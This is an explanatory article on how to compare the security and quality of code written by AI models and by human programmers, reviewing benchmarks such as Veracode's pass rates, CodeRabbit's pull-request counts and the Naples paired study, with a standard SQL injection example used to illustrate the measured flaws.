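# Comparing the security and code quality of AI-written and human-written programs built to the same specification

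## What a matched comparison measures

Large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, can write computer programs from a description in ordinary language. A matched comparison gives the same description to a model and a human programmer and measures how their programs differ. The properties compared here are security, meaning how well a program withstands attempts to abuse it, and code quality, meaning how easily another programmer can read, check and change it. The measured difference is specific to the conditions of the study, such as its tasks and programmers. Several well-known figures about AI-written code come from other kinds of measurement, though they look like results of matched comparisons.

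### One task and two programs

Suppose a company wants a function (a named piece of program that takes inputs and returns a result) that looks up a customer's email address. The specification is the text that the writer receives. It states what the program must do, with which inputs, outputs and errors: take a database connection and a username, return the matching address, and return nothing if no such user exists. The function signature fixes the function's name, its parameters, their types and the return type:

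```python
def find_email(db, username: str) -> str | None:
```

Tests attach at this point. If both writers keep to the signature, one test script can call either program. Now suppose that the human programmer fetches the record with the first line below and the model does it with the second (the roles could just as well be reversed):

```python
row = db.execute("SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = ?", (username,)).fetchone()

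row = db.execute(f"SELECT email FROM users WHERE name = '{username}'").fetchone()
```

Functional tests check whether a program does what the specification requires. Here, they check that looking up a stored user returns an address and looking up an unknown user returns nothing, and both programs pass. The programs behave differently when somebody enters `x' OR '1'='1` as a username. In the human version, the database treats the whole string as a name and finds nobody. In the model's version, the first quotation mark closes the name early and the rest becomes part of the query. The query's condition is then true for every record, so the function returns a stranger's address. This flaw is called SQL injection, after the database query language SQL, and is listed as CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of security flaw.

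A static analyser, a tool that searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it, would probably flag the model's line. Each such warning is called a finding, and it may not be a real flaw. If the username only ever came from a fixed list inside the program, the analyser could give the same warning even though no attacker could exploit the line. An exploit test instead attacks the running program, here with the string above, and records whether the attack succeeds. Functional tests sometimes catch a security flaw by accident. A user called O'Brien would crash the model's version because the apostrophe ends the name too soon, but a test would reveal this only if the tester thought to include such a name.

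The human program in this example is the human reference, and comparing each AI program with a human program for the same task is a paired comparison. Pairing holds the task constant. Both writers had to query a database, so the extra finding cannot come from one of them having a riskier task. A single pair is still weak evidence. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated*, stress that both people and models may write different code for the same task on different occasions, so a comparison needs many tasks and repeated attempts.

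### Who wrote the program

Claims about AI-written code often confuse three questions: how good are the programs written by a model alone, by a person alone, and by a person with an AI assistant? A comparison of AI and human programs has to answer the first two on the same tasks. Assisted programming needs its own experiment because nobody can work out its results from the other two. Those results may depend on whether the programmer is careful enough to spot the injection above or hurriedly accepts it along with fifty lines of good code.

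Experiments on assisted programmers have produced conflicting results. As Egli and Balebako summarise them, Perry and colleagues found in 2023 that participants with access to an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one. Sandoval and colleagues, in a randomised trial published the same year, found that an assistant made novices' programs work slightly better and did not make them less secure. Both experiments compared people with and without an assistant, so they did not measure the security of programs that a model writes alone. The assistants they used are also now more than three years old.

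Researchers also mix up these questions. Livshits (2026) writes in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that recent studies "consistently find" more security issues in code from language models than in human-written baselines. One study Livshits cites, by Yan and colleagues, reports that models produce vulnerable Python code at rates between 9.8% and 42.1%. Those rates are for models alone. Another, by Chong and colleagues, compared C programs by the model GPT-4o with human-written equivalents. Static analysis found 11.2% more security issues in the GPT-4o programs on exercises from the practice site LeetCode and 7.1% more on algorithm tasks. Only the work by Chong and colleagues bears on the claim. "Consistently" also looks too strong, since Egli and Balebako reviewed a different handful of human–model comparisons and call the findings contradictory and partly dependent on the task.

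### Veracode's pass rate

Veracode, which sells software for finding security flaws, has tested language models on the same 80 coding tasks since 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the method. There are five tasks for each combination of four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw. In each task, the model completes a function described in a comment. Every function can be written securely or insecurely, and the prompt contains no security advice. Veracode then runs its own static analyser on the code, and the code passes if the analyser does not detect the flaw being tested.

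The average pass rate was 55% in the spring. In July, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported an average of 56%, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scoring highest at 68%. In late October, Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score at 73%.

None of these editions gave the 80 tasks to human programmers, so Veracode's figures cannot show whether models do better or worse than people. A 38% failure rate would be worse than the programmers' rate if they failed 10% of the tasks, but better if they failed 60%. The models do worst on log injection (untrusted input that reaches a log file, where an attacker can forge entries) and cross-site scripting (untrusted text that a web page runs as code). Avoiding either flaw requires tracing data through the whole program, which Veracode's original report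 called "difficult even for humans", so programmers might do as badly as the models on these tasks.

The average also depends heavily on the choice of tasks, as the rates by type of flaw make plain:

| Security pass rate | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | 15% | 15% | 18% |
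| Log injection (CWE-117) | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Plain mean of the four | 49% | 49% | 50.4% |
| Average that Veracode published | 55% | 56% | 62% |

The models would have scored above 80% on a test with only SQL injection tasks and near 13% on one with only log injection tasks.

The last two rows do not fit together. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, noticed this for October and suggested that Veracode might weight the categories unequally or use more tasks in some than in others. Different task counts seem inconsistent with the spring description, which lists twenty tasks for every type of flaw, and Veracode has not published a weighting. Vonk also points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of the six-point rise may come from stronger new models. The mean of the four types rose by only about one point over the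 same months. The record is also uncertain, because the October announcement lists 68% as the previous high, although the spring update had already reported 70 to 72% for OpenAI's reasoning models.

Veracode measures how often a model, left to its defaults, writes code that the company's own analyser flags for one of four flaws. The July tests used raw models, without the extra tools, guardrails or human review that surround a model in a working product. That is a reasonable design for comparing models on the same tasks. It doesn't show whether the programs do their job, because the other rate Veracode reports, close to 100%, covers only correct syntax. Veracode also has a commercial interest in the results. Vonk reports that its October post concludes that a mid-tier model combined with the company's scanner beats a top model without one.

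### CodeRabbit's issues per pull request

CodeRabbit, which sells an AI tool for reviewing code, examined 470 pull requests from open-source projects on GitHub in *Our new report* (2025). A pull request is a proposed set of changes to an existing project, submitted for review. CodeRabbit counted 10.83 issues per pull request in the 320 that showed signs of AI co-authorship and 6.45 in the 150 that it took to be human work, a ratio of about 1.7.

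The two groups did different work, however. One pull request may correct a misspelt label and another may add a payment system, and the study did not match tasks across the groups. CodeRabbit also counted issues per pull request without adjusting for length. It would have found the same two numbers if the AI-assisted changes were 1.7 times as long as the human ones and had the same number of issues per line. CodeRabbit adds that pull requests with very many issues were much more common in the AI group, and a few of those can raise an average a lot.

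CodeRabbit acknowledges that it could not confirm who wrote each pull request. It looked for signals of AI involvement and assumed that pull requests without them were human. Programmers who used an assistant and left no trace were therefore counted in the human group, which would make the measured gap too small if their code resembled the rest of the AI code. Longer or harder jobs in the AI group would make the gap too large. The data do not show which error is bigger. "Co-authored" also means that a person worked with an assistant, so the figure does not describe what a model writes alone.

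A project maintainer can still use the result to anticipate review work. In this sample, changes that showed signs of AI had more than three times as many readability issues and up to 2.74 times as many security issues as the other changes. Only a paired design can show whether a person would have made fewer mistakes on the same change.

### Equivalent conditions for people and models

A comparison can use matched tasks and still be unfair if one side works under a handicap. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, took this problem from research on infants and animals. Competence is what a creature or system knows or can do in principle, while performance is what it does on a given occasion, under limits such as poor memory or motor control. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but in experiments they stared longer at objects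 floating without support than at objects resting on a surface. The dropping therefore probably came from weak motor control. Some differences remain even when researchers work around a handicap. Researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language because a chimpanzee's vocal tract may not suit speech, and Nim still failed to learn grammar.

Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" when it accounts for the limits each side works under, so that a difference in results does not merely reflect those limits. Firestone gives three guidelines: put human-like constraints on the machine, put machine-like constraints on the people, or align the task to each species. The examples come mainly from image recognition, but the guidelines also apply to programming. A model that has one attempt and cannot run its code is at a disadvantage against a programmer who can test and correct theirs.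 To make the comparison fairer, the researcher can let the model run its code or stop the programmer from doing so.

A comparison can put either side at a disadvantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems that act with some independence, notes that human participants may receive instructions and practice trials while models get only the question. It also describes an opposite bias, in which researchers hold models to standards that humans would not meet either. Researchers can easily make that mistake when they report a model's pass rate without testing humans on the same tasks.

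Egli and Balebako, of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, turned the idea into a framework for code, with open-source software that runs the comparison. They require that people and models receive the same functional requirements and security constraints, so a researcher who warns the model about injection must warn the programmers too. One earlier study gave models worked examples and additional training, which Egli and Balebako would accept as fair only if the humans had also had several attempts. By this standard, the fairness of even the Naples study, in which Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (September 2026) paired 787,562 human functions with AI versions, depends on exactly what the models received.

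Giving people and models identical instructions is in tension with Firestone's third guideline, which allows each side a different task, as when Nim's teachers did not require him to speak. Egli and Balebako concede that a shared prompt may suit neither people nor models best, but they accept this to keep the results comparable. In their trial run, some models replied with the answer to an exercise instead of a program that computes it. People usually understand that the exercise calls for code, but a model may need to be told. The researcher can add that instruction to both prompts without disadvantaging the programmers. This solution doesn't work for a prompt that researchers have tuned at length to suit one model, because a person may find it tiresome or confusing to read.

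Under the remaining rules, all programs run in identical containers, which are sealed environments with the same operating system, libraries and share of the hardware, so that a missing library cannot make one side's program fail. Expertise should match as well. Egli and Balebako suggest mapping types of model to levels of human experience, for instance base models to students and reasoning models to senior developers. This is the least precise part of the framework, because they give no test for which model to compare with which programmer. The choice can decide the result, since a model may outperform students but do worse than professionals on the same tasks.

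The next step is a functional gate, which requires a program to pass its functional tests before any security analysis begins. Without the gate, a function that returns nothing and never touches the database would count as free of SQL injection. But the gate shrinks the sample, and it may remove more programs from one group than from the other.

Finally, the software stores the text of each exercise, the model's settings, the time, the raw reply, the execution log and the security results in one database. It resets the environment after every trial, and the models never see their scores, so they cannot learn from earlier attempts. Livshits, summarising a study by Sallou and colleagues, notes that companies update their models without public documentation. A result from one month may therefore be impossible to reproduce in another, but a later reader can at least establish from the records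 which model and settings produced each program.

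## Choosing the tasks

The tasks limit what a comparison can find. Veracode's pass rates, for example, vary widely between types of flaw. The tasks can also favour one side, especially when researchers choose them because someone has already failed them.

### Where tasks come from

The largest comparisons use code that people have already published. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), the Naples study, uses functions from about 34,000 GitHub repositories. Improta and colleagues gave the AI models each function's signature and docstring, a short description that programmers place next to the code, and used the original function as the human reference. These tasks resemble everyday work, so most of them have little to do with security. The security analyser flagged only 5.6% of the human functions in Python, 3.0% in Java and 8.9% in C. A random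 hundred Java functions would therefore contain about three flagged human programs, too few to compare types of flaw. The functions also come without tests or the code that calls them, so Improta and colleagues could not check whether the AI versions did what the docstrings described. A function without a docstring cannot become a task, which leaves out undocumented code, perhaps including code written in a hurry.

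Programs for contest puzzles are easy to test because each puzzle has a known right answer, and there are often hundreds of published human solutions. Egli and Balebako used 13 exercises in their trial run, some from the 2024 edition of Advent of Code, a yearly puzzle series, and some from a set of security exercises on the teaching site w3resource. Their analyser reported too few security issues for a statistical conclusion. The issues clustered by exercise, and the human programs seemed to contain the same ones as the AI programs. A typical puzzle reads some numbers and prints another number. It involves no user, password or database, so neither a person nor a model can introduce an injection flaw. A tie on such puzzles is therefore not evidence that the two write equally secure code.

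Puzzles are better at showing differences in speed. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a test on LeetCode problems in which GPT-4's code took on average 3.12 times as long to run as the human reference solutions. But old puzzles may be in the models' training data. Kadam retested techniques for improving AI code on HumanEval+, a set of short exercises that the models had probably seen, and on contests held after training had ended. Many of the techniques lowered correctness on HumanEval+, but none changed it reliably on the contests. Researchers who use puzzles should prefer ones newer than the models.

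Forums such as Stack Overflow can supply both tasks and human-written programs, because programmers describe real problems there and others post answers. Questions about passwords or databases suit a security comparison because code that answers them can easily contain flaws. But people often write an answer to explain an idea, and they may leave out checks that they would include in a finished product. If a model is given the same question and asked for working code, its program is compared with human code that was written for a different purpose.

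Researchers can also write scenarios around a CWE type. Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code, unfinished programs in which a naive completion could introduce a high-risk flaw. Kadam reports that about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Veracode's 80 tasks follow the same idea. Scenarios produce many flaws from few tasks and show which types a writer avoids. However, the flaw rates do not carry over to everyday code, where such situations are rarer. Scenarios also come without human programs, so the researcher has to recruit programmers.

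Whole applications leave the most room for error, including flaws that no single function contains, such as a page that relies on a login check that another part of the program never makes. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, BaxBench, in which models write an entire server program from scratch, given a specification of the requests it must answer. According to Kadam, exploit tests succeeded on around half of each model's correct programs. Human-written programs are hard to obtain for this comparison because few programmers will write a whole application for a study.

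A feature request for an existing project is a middle option. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 such requests. People had already written the reference solutions, which average 175 lines, compared with 8 to 20 lines in four earlier sets of short security tasks.

### Selection on past failure

Flaws are rare in a random sample, so many researchers choose tasks on which somebody has already failed. This can bias the comparison against the writer, human or model, whose failures were used to choose the tasks. Suppose a programmer and a model each write a flawed program for one task in ten, by chance. Out of 1,000 tasks, the programmer fails 100. If the researcher gives only those 100 to the model, it fails about 10. The human failure rate is now 100% and the model's is 10%, although the two are equally good. Starting from the model's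 failures would reverse the result. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the second writer would fail more than 10% of the chosen tasks, but the bias would remain.

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, tested Copilot on code in which people had introduced vulnerabilities. They started from 4,432 repairs of C and C++ flaws in public projects and kept the 2,226 that changed a single block in a single file. They used 153 of these, starting with the most recent. For each one, they cut the file off just before the flawed code and let Copilot continue. Copilot repeated the human flaw in 51 cases (33.3%), wrote the later repair in 39 (25.5%) and produced something else in 63 (41.2%).

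Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot is "not as bad as human developers" at introducing vulnerabilities, but they included only cases where a human developer had introduced one, so Copilot could not do worse than the humans in any of the 153 cases. A second group of programmers working from the same files would probably have avoided some of the flaws too, and that would not make them better than programmers in general.

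The 33.3% measures only how often Copilot repeated a known human mistake, which is a narrower question than the one in the title. It is not Copilot's full failure rate, since Asare and colleagues did not check the 63 other programs for different flaws. Their filter may also have helped Copilot, because it removed every repair that touched more than one place, and they observed that Copilot did better on flaws with relatively simple fixes.

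Newer benchmarks select tasks in the same way. Each SusVibes task asks an agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself, to add a feature that a person once implemented with a vulnerability. Zhao and colleagues accepted a task only if the original human version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests. SWE-agent with the model Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often, on 57% of the tasks. Its joint pass rate, the share of all tasks for which the program both works and resists the security tests, was 11.8%. Kadam found that agents with current models still write working but insecure code on about four in ten of these tasks. The human joint pass rate on the same tasks is 0% because of the entry rule, so SusVibes can rank agents against one another but not against people.

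Chen and colleagues argue that a fair comparison has to put agents in the same situation in which a person introduced a vulnerability. They traced each flaw back to the change that introduced it, so that the agent works on the code as the person found it. Zhao and colleagues start from the version of the project just before the repair, when the flaw has often been there for a while. Chen and colleagues' approach makes the conditions more equal, but all 105 of their tasks are still selected from cases where a person introduced a vulnerability. The best agent wrote correct and secure code for 23.8% of them.

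### CQBench and Claude Opus 4.8

CQBench, which Improta and colleagues published with the Naples study, selects in the opposite direction. Its tasks are ones that went badly for three older AI models: DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C). The starting pool was the 627,327 tasks with complete measurements for the human program and all three AI programs. A task had to pass four gates:

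1. **Size.** A model's program counts only if its functions average at least 10% of the length of the human ones, or at least 10% of their Halstead volume, a measure of how many symbols a program contains and how varied they are. This removes nearly empty programs.
2. **Findings.** At least two models with programs of sufficient size must each have three or more findings. Both security warnings and warnings about ordinary defects, such as unused parameters, count.
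3. **Agreement.** Those same models must share at least one type of defect or one CWE type.
4. **Human reference.** The human program must be syntactically readable, have the required signature and contain more than trivial code.

This left 27,346 tasks, or 4.4% of the pool. Half of them (13,693) qualified only through a shared defect type, 3,176 only through a shared CWE type, and 10,477 through both. Selection did not depend on the number of findings in the human program.

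Improta and colleagues then drew 600 of the tasks, 200 per language, and had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from May 2026, write one program for each. The table gives the share of programs with at least one security finding, and the share with at least one finding that the analyser rates as severe:

| | Any security finding: human | Any security finding: Claude | Severe finding: human | Severe finding: Claude |
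|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 15.5% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Java | 12.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 40.0% | 46.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |
| All 600 tasks | 22.7% | 30.2% | 6.3% | 8.0% |

The gap in the first two columns is statistically significant in Python, borderline in C and not significant in Java. Severe findings differ significantly only in Python, where Claude's programs had 26 findings for command injection (untrusted text that reaches the operating system as a command) and the human programs had 8.

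Selection could in principle account for the whole gap. The Naples study found that AI models' code is statistically closer to other AI code than to human code. If Claude shares the older models' habits, the gates selected tasks on which those habits do harm and excluded tasks on which people tend to make mistakes and models do not. The selected tasks make up 4.4% of the pool, so a 7.5-point difference on them adds about a third of a point to the difference over the whole pool. Claude would match the human programmers overall if its rate on the remaining tasks were only about a third of a point lower than theirs, and the 600 tasks cannot show whether it is.

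Still, selection is probably not the only cause. The human references also did much worse here than in the full collection, where the analyser flagged 3.0% of them in Java and 8.9% in C, so the gates selected tasks that are risky for everybody. Most of the tasks qualified through ordinary defects, and on those Claude had about as many findings as the human programs (933 against 947). In Python, all three older models had more flagged programs than people did even before any selection, but the gap was at most 2.5 points, compared with 12.5 for Claude on the selected tasks.

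Improta and colleagues call the benchmark "failure-derived". They treat it as a stress test and do not extend its rates to the original population of tasks. They also point out that Claude took no part in the selection, so nothing guaranteed it a high failure rate. Yet on 62.8% of the tasks, Claude's program had a finding of the same type that the older models had shared. This is good evidence that the three older models were not simply unlucky on these tasks. It does not settle the comparison with people, because the more closely Claude repeats the older models' findings, the more it is disadvantaged by a set of tasks chosen for those findings. The same percentage for the human references would help to show how far these tasks are hard for everyone and how far they are hard for AI models in particular.

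### The exercise and the model

The choice of exercises matters even when nobody has selected them for past failures. Egli and Balebako gave each of their 13 exercises to each of five OpenAI models 60 times, and 67% of the planned 3,900 programs produced the right answer. They then fitted a statistical model to predict correctness from the exercise and the AI model, and removed each predictor in turn. The deviance, which measures how badly the predictions fit the data, rose by 1,693.59 without the exercise and by 397.81 without the AI model. They concluded that the exercise was the better predictor of correctness.

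These totals make the difference look larger than it is. With 13 exercises, the statistical model has 12 values to adjust, called degrees of freedom, and with five AI models it has 4. A predictor with more degrees of freedom has more chances to explain the results. Per degree of freedom, the rise is about 141 for the exercise and 99 for the AI model, so the ratio falls from 4.3 to 1.4. Both figures also depend on which exercises and models were tested. The exercises ranged from beginner to expert level, while all five models came from one company. With exercises of similar difficulty and a wider range of models, the order could reverse.

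The calculation covers only correctness and includes no human programs, but it is still a warning for human–AI comparisons, because another set of 13 exercises could have produced quite different pass rates. A researcher who picks exercises by hand can therefore influence the result without meaning to.

### From population to sample

It is safest to fix the rules for choosing tasks before looking at any of the programs. The first step is to define the population, meaning all the tasks that the result should apply to, such as "Python functions in public web applications that receive text from a user". The definition should depend on what a task involves, not on how a person or a model did on it. The flaws under study should also be able to occur in the tasks, so a comparison of security would exclude most programming puzzles.

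The second step is to list the tasks that fit the definition and draw from the list at random. The number to draw depends on the planned analysis. If risky tasks are rare, the researcher can draw more of them and correct for it afterwards. For example, if one function in ten uses a database, the researcher might sample 100 that do and 100 that don't. If 30% of the AI programs that use a database and 2% of the others have a flaw, the estimate for the population is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%. The plain average of the 200 programs would be 16%, more than three times the correct estimate.

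The third step is to record every exclusion with its reason. Chen and colleagues began with 4,993 vulnerabilities. They found a candidate for the change that introduced the flaw in 1,632 cases and confirmed it in 254 by running the attack. Usable tests existed for 232, and 105 remained after quality checks. Only 2% of the original list remained, but readers can see at which stage the rest were dropped. For example, the quality checks removed 127 tasks, some because they were too complex, so the results may not hold for the hardest tasks.

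A researcher who needs failure-prone tasks can still use them if half are chosen from human failures and half from AI failures, and if both sides then write new programs for every task. The people who write the new programs should not be those whose failures were used to choose the tasks, and the results should exclude any program used in choosing them.

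## Writing one specification and one function signature for both sides

If the human and the model receive different information about a task, the comparison measures that difference as well as the difference between the human and the model. Researchers who recruit programmers can avoid this by giving everyone the same specification. This is harder with existing human code, because the programmers never worked from a specification that researchers could now give to a model.

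### Docstrings as specifications

In the Naples study, Improta and colleagues used the docstring and signature of each human function as the specification for the AI models. A model might receive no more than this invented example:

```python
def cached_path(self, key):
    """Return the path of the cached file for the given key. If the file
    does not exist yet, download it first and store it in the cache."""
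```

This docstring is about as long as the average one in the study. Python docstrings averaged 25.7 tokens (words and symbols), and the human-written functions averaged 87.2. The figures for Java were similar. In C, docstrings averaged 39.4 tokens and functions 81.5. The code is roughly two to three times as long as its description, so the model has to work out the details that the docstring leaves out.

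The Python and Java functions came from *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning* (Xu, Ni and colleagues, 2024), which had already paired them with programs by ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues first removed docstrings that would make poor requests, such as those with web addresses, questions or "TODO" notes, and then the shortest 10% and longest 10% of the rest. ChatGPT still returned empty, incomplete or no code for 14% of the Python descriptions and 19% of the Java ones. They attributed at least some of these failures to insufficient information and dropped the failed tasks. For the remaining tasks, the docstring was enough for ChatGPT to attempt a function, but not necessarily enough to reproduce the original's behavior.

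Their prompt also contained no signature. Improta and colleagues describe the docstring and signature as the fixed input for all their models, but they reused these ChatGPT programs for Python and Java. The description is therefore accurate only for the other two models in those languages and for all three models in C. Without the signature, ChatGPT wrote Python functions with 1.66 parameters on average, compared with 2.32 for the human functions, and with names about four characters longer. The names in the DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder programs are within about half a character of the human average. The same test script could not call both a human function and a ChatGPT function if their names and parameters differed.

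### What the original author knew

Egli and Balebako object that models in this design "started with a different task than the humans". In the `cached_path` example, the human author knew which server to download from and where the cache folder was. The project may have had a helper function that turned a key into a safe file name, and perhaps a rule that every download needs a time limit. None of this is in the docstring, because people write docstrings for colleagues who want to call the function and need to know what it returns. A model given only the docstring has to invent the server address and may leave out the time limit. A reviewer would call the missing time limit a defect, even though the model was never given the rule.

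The missing context can also distort the results for human code. If the human function passes the key to a helper that removes dangerous characters, an analyser that sees only that function cannot determine that the key is safe. Several people may also have corrected and extended the human functions over the years. Improta and colleagues attribute the greater length of the human functions, roughly double that of the AI versions, to error handling, edge cases, configuration and input checks that the models leave out. If the docstring asked for none of these, the models still did what it described.

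Improta and colleagues defend their paired design by comparing it with an earlier large study by Mao and colleagues, who searched public projects for code that looked AI-written. Mao and colleagues had to guess who wrote each piece and had no human version of the same function. Pairing provides one, so Improta and colleagues regard any difference as "attributable to authorship rather than to task selection or repository norms". The conference version of their study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), adds that developers usually send an assistant a short description and fit the resulting function into a larger project themselves. The design also suits a large study, since writing 787,562 specifications by hand would be impractical.

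Pairing rules out the explanation that people and models worked on different kinds of function. It doesn't answer Egli and Balebako's objection, because the people and models still had different information. The study compares a person working inside a project with a model that has a docstring. That comparison was more useful when programmers mostly asked chatbots for single functions than it is now that agents work inside whole projects, as in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Improta and colleagues say that richer prompts or agents could give different results, but they list this as a limit on generalising. The objection also concerns the cause of the differences in their own data.

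A researcher who wants to use existing human code can give the model the project as it stood before the person wrote the function, as Chen and colleagues did. This supplies the helper functions but not the rules that people only discussed aloud. The alternative is to write complete specifications and recruit people to write new programs. Expanding the human function's docstring until it covers everything the code does is quicker, but it leaks the human solution into the specification. A sentence such as "reject keys that contain a slash" gives the model a security decision that the original author had to make alone.

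### The same text for a person and a model

Licorish, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human and LLM Generated Code*, started from tasks instead of finished code. A fourth-year computing student and GPT-4 both wrote a Python program for each of 72 tasks, and the researchers ran the same test cases on both sets of programs. Egli and Balebako consider this fairer than the docstring design because both sides had the same prompt.

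There is little evidence, however, that GPT-4 and the student received identical prompts. Licorish and colleagues print only GPT-4's prompt. The original task was to approximate the sine function with a series expansion, and the prompt adds a request for error handling and explanatory comments. They describe such additions as an effort to improve the model's output. If the student did not receive the same request, the difference in prompts could explain part of the result. GPT-4's programs had an average cyclomatic complexity (the number of separate paths through the code) of 5.0, against 3.1 for the student's. Licorish and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 tends to add extra checks, but a request for error handling would also produce them.

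The printed prompt is also ambiguous. It does not name the function or say whether the angle is in degrees or radians. The tests used angles such as π/6, so a program written correctly for degrees would fail. A program that required the number of series terms as a second argument would crash if the test passed only the angle. Any such failures would not reflect programming skill, and a more exact specification would have prevented them. GPT-4's programs passed 87.3% of the tests and the student's passed 54.9%.

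*Can LLMs Generate Higher Quality Code Than Humans* (Jamil, Abid and Shamail, 2025) compares one fixed set of human solutions to the HumanEval exercises with 984 programs that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 wrote from simple, instructional and enhanced prompts. Varying the prompts shows how much the result depends on wording. Reporting only the best prompt would make the comparison unfair, because the human programmers had only one version of their instructions.

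### What a shared signature settles and distorts

A signature such as `sine(radians: float) -> float` would have removed most of the doubts about the sine task, since it names the function, gives the unit and allows only one argument. It also stops one writer from delivering a function and the other a program that asks for input. The researcher still has to check that both sides followed it. DeepSeek-Coder received the signatures in C, but its functions average 1.75 parameters and the human-written ones 2.17. A fair rule counts a changed signature as a failure on either side, since it would break the code that calls the function.

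A function signature contains design decisions, some of which affect security. For example, a task might be to convert an image with an external program. The signature `convert(command: str)` passes the entire command as one string, and the obvious way to run it is through the operating system's shell, where an attacker can append further commands. With `convert(source: str, target: str)`, the writer can call the program directly. A researcher who copies signatures from existing code passes the original author's good and bad decisions on to the model.

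Analysers may then report the signature itself. Clang-Tidy, the tool that Improta and colleagues used to find defects in C code, warns when two neighbouring parameters have the same type, because a caller could swap them by mistake. This check produced 96.2% of the warnings about interfaces in the human code and 94.1% of those in the code by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. The original author chose those parameters, and the model repeated them. Such warnings make the two sides look more alike than they are, so the comparison should leave them out.

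The hardest cases are parameters that make sense only inside the original project. In `cached_path`, the parameter `self` is an object that holds the cache folder and other settings. The human author could look up what it contains, but the model is given only the name `self` and has to guess the contents or write the function without using it.

### Unused parameters in C

An unused parameter is one that the function accepts and then ignores. It often points to a forgotten step, and it confuses the next programmer, who may assume that the value matters. Improta and colleagues found more of them in the code of every model than in human code:

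| Unused parameters | Human | OpenAI model | Qwen2.5-Coder | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, warnings | 17,435 | 22,567 | 52,932 | 87,606 |
| C, per 100 functions | 6 | 8 | 19 | 31 |
| Python, warnings | about 27,000 | 32,992 | 213,264 | 111,703 |
| Python, per 100 functions | 9 | 12 | 75 | 39 |

They suggest that the models all tend to copy parameters from the prompt without using them. Missing context is another possible cause. C projects often pass a function a pointer to a structure, a bundle of related values defined elsewhere in the project. Without that definition, a model lacks information about the structure's contents, so the safest code it can write may leave the pointer unused. Some unused parameters are also unavoidable, because a function that a library calls must accept every argument the library passes, even those it doesn't need. This probably accounts for many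 of the 17,435 human cases.

In C, all three models had the same docstrings and signatures, yet DeepSeek-Coder left almost four times as many parameters unused as gpt-oss-20B. Missing context alone cannot explain the gap, because all three models lacked the same context, though they may have responded to that differently. If a model guesses what a structure contains and writes code based on the guess, the parameter counts as used, even if the function would not compile in the real project. The count therefore favours guessing over leaving the pointer alone. Length also plays a part, since DeepSeek-Coder's C functions average 7 lines and gpt-oss-20B's average 14.5, and shorter functions have fewer places to use a parameter. The prompts also differed beyond the docstring and signature, as one model's published C example includes an instruction to use the exact signature and the other two models'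 examples do not.

The Python rows fit the missing-context explanation better. ChatGPT was given no signature for Python and chose its own parameters, leaving only slightly more of them unused than people did. The two models that were given the human signatures left far more unused. Some of their unused-parameter warnings may concern `self`, which the Python analyser ignores inside a class but can flag in a standalone function. The evidence is still indirect because ChatGPT is also a different model from those two.

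Both causes probably contribute. Without the rest of the project, a model cannot properly use some of the parameters in a signature, and models differ in how often they leave such parameters unused. To separate the two causes, a researcher could have the same models rewrite the functions for a random thousand of the C tasks, this time with the structure definitions and one piece of code that calls the function. The count of unused parameters should include only those that the human function uses. If DeepSeek-Coder's rate fell to near that of gpt-oss-20B, missing context would be the main cause, but if it barely changed, the main cause would be the model's own habits.

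### Types, errors, libraries and input

Besides the signature, the specification has to define every behavior that the tests check. Python does not enforce the types in a signature, so the text should give the unit of a number, say whether "nothing found" means an empty value or an error, and name the error. The instruction in the GPT-4 prompt above, "Include error handling for invalid inputs", allows one writer to raise an error and another to print a message and continue. A test that expects an error would fail the second program, even though its writer followed the instruction.

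Many programs in Egli and Balebako's trial failed because of how they received their input. The researchers put the input data in the same text as the exercise, and some models wrote programs that looked for a file such as `password.txt`, which did not exist, or waited for someone to type. Others left out the line that supplies the data. Failures with no output were one of the two most common kinds. These misunderstandings mostly disappear when the test passes the data through a function signature.

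Both writers should also know in advance which libraries and versions they may use. Licorish and colleagues found missing or badly ordered imports in 55% of GPT-4's files and 40% of the student's, and GPT-4 sometimes used outdated libraries with known flaws. The choice of libraries also affects how hard a security task is. If a web framework has a ready-made function for storing passwords, the programmer only has to decide whether to use it. Without that function, the programmer has to assemble the protection from parts and can make a mistake at each step.

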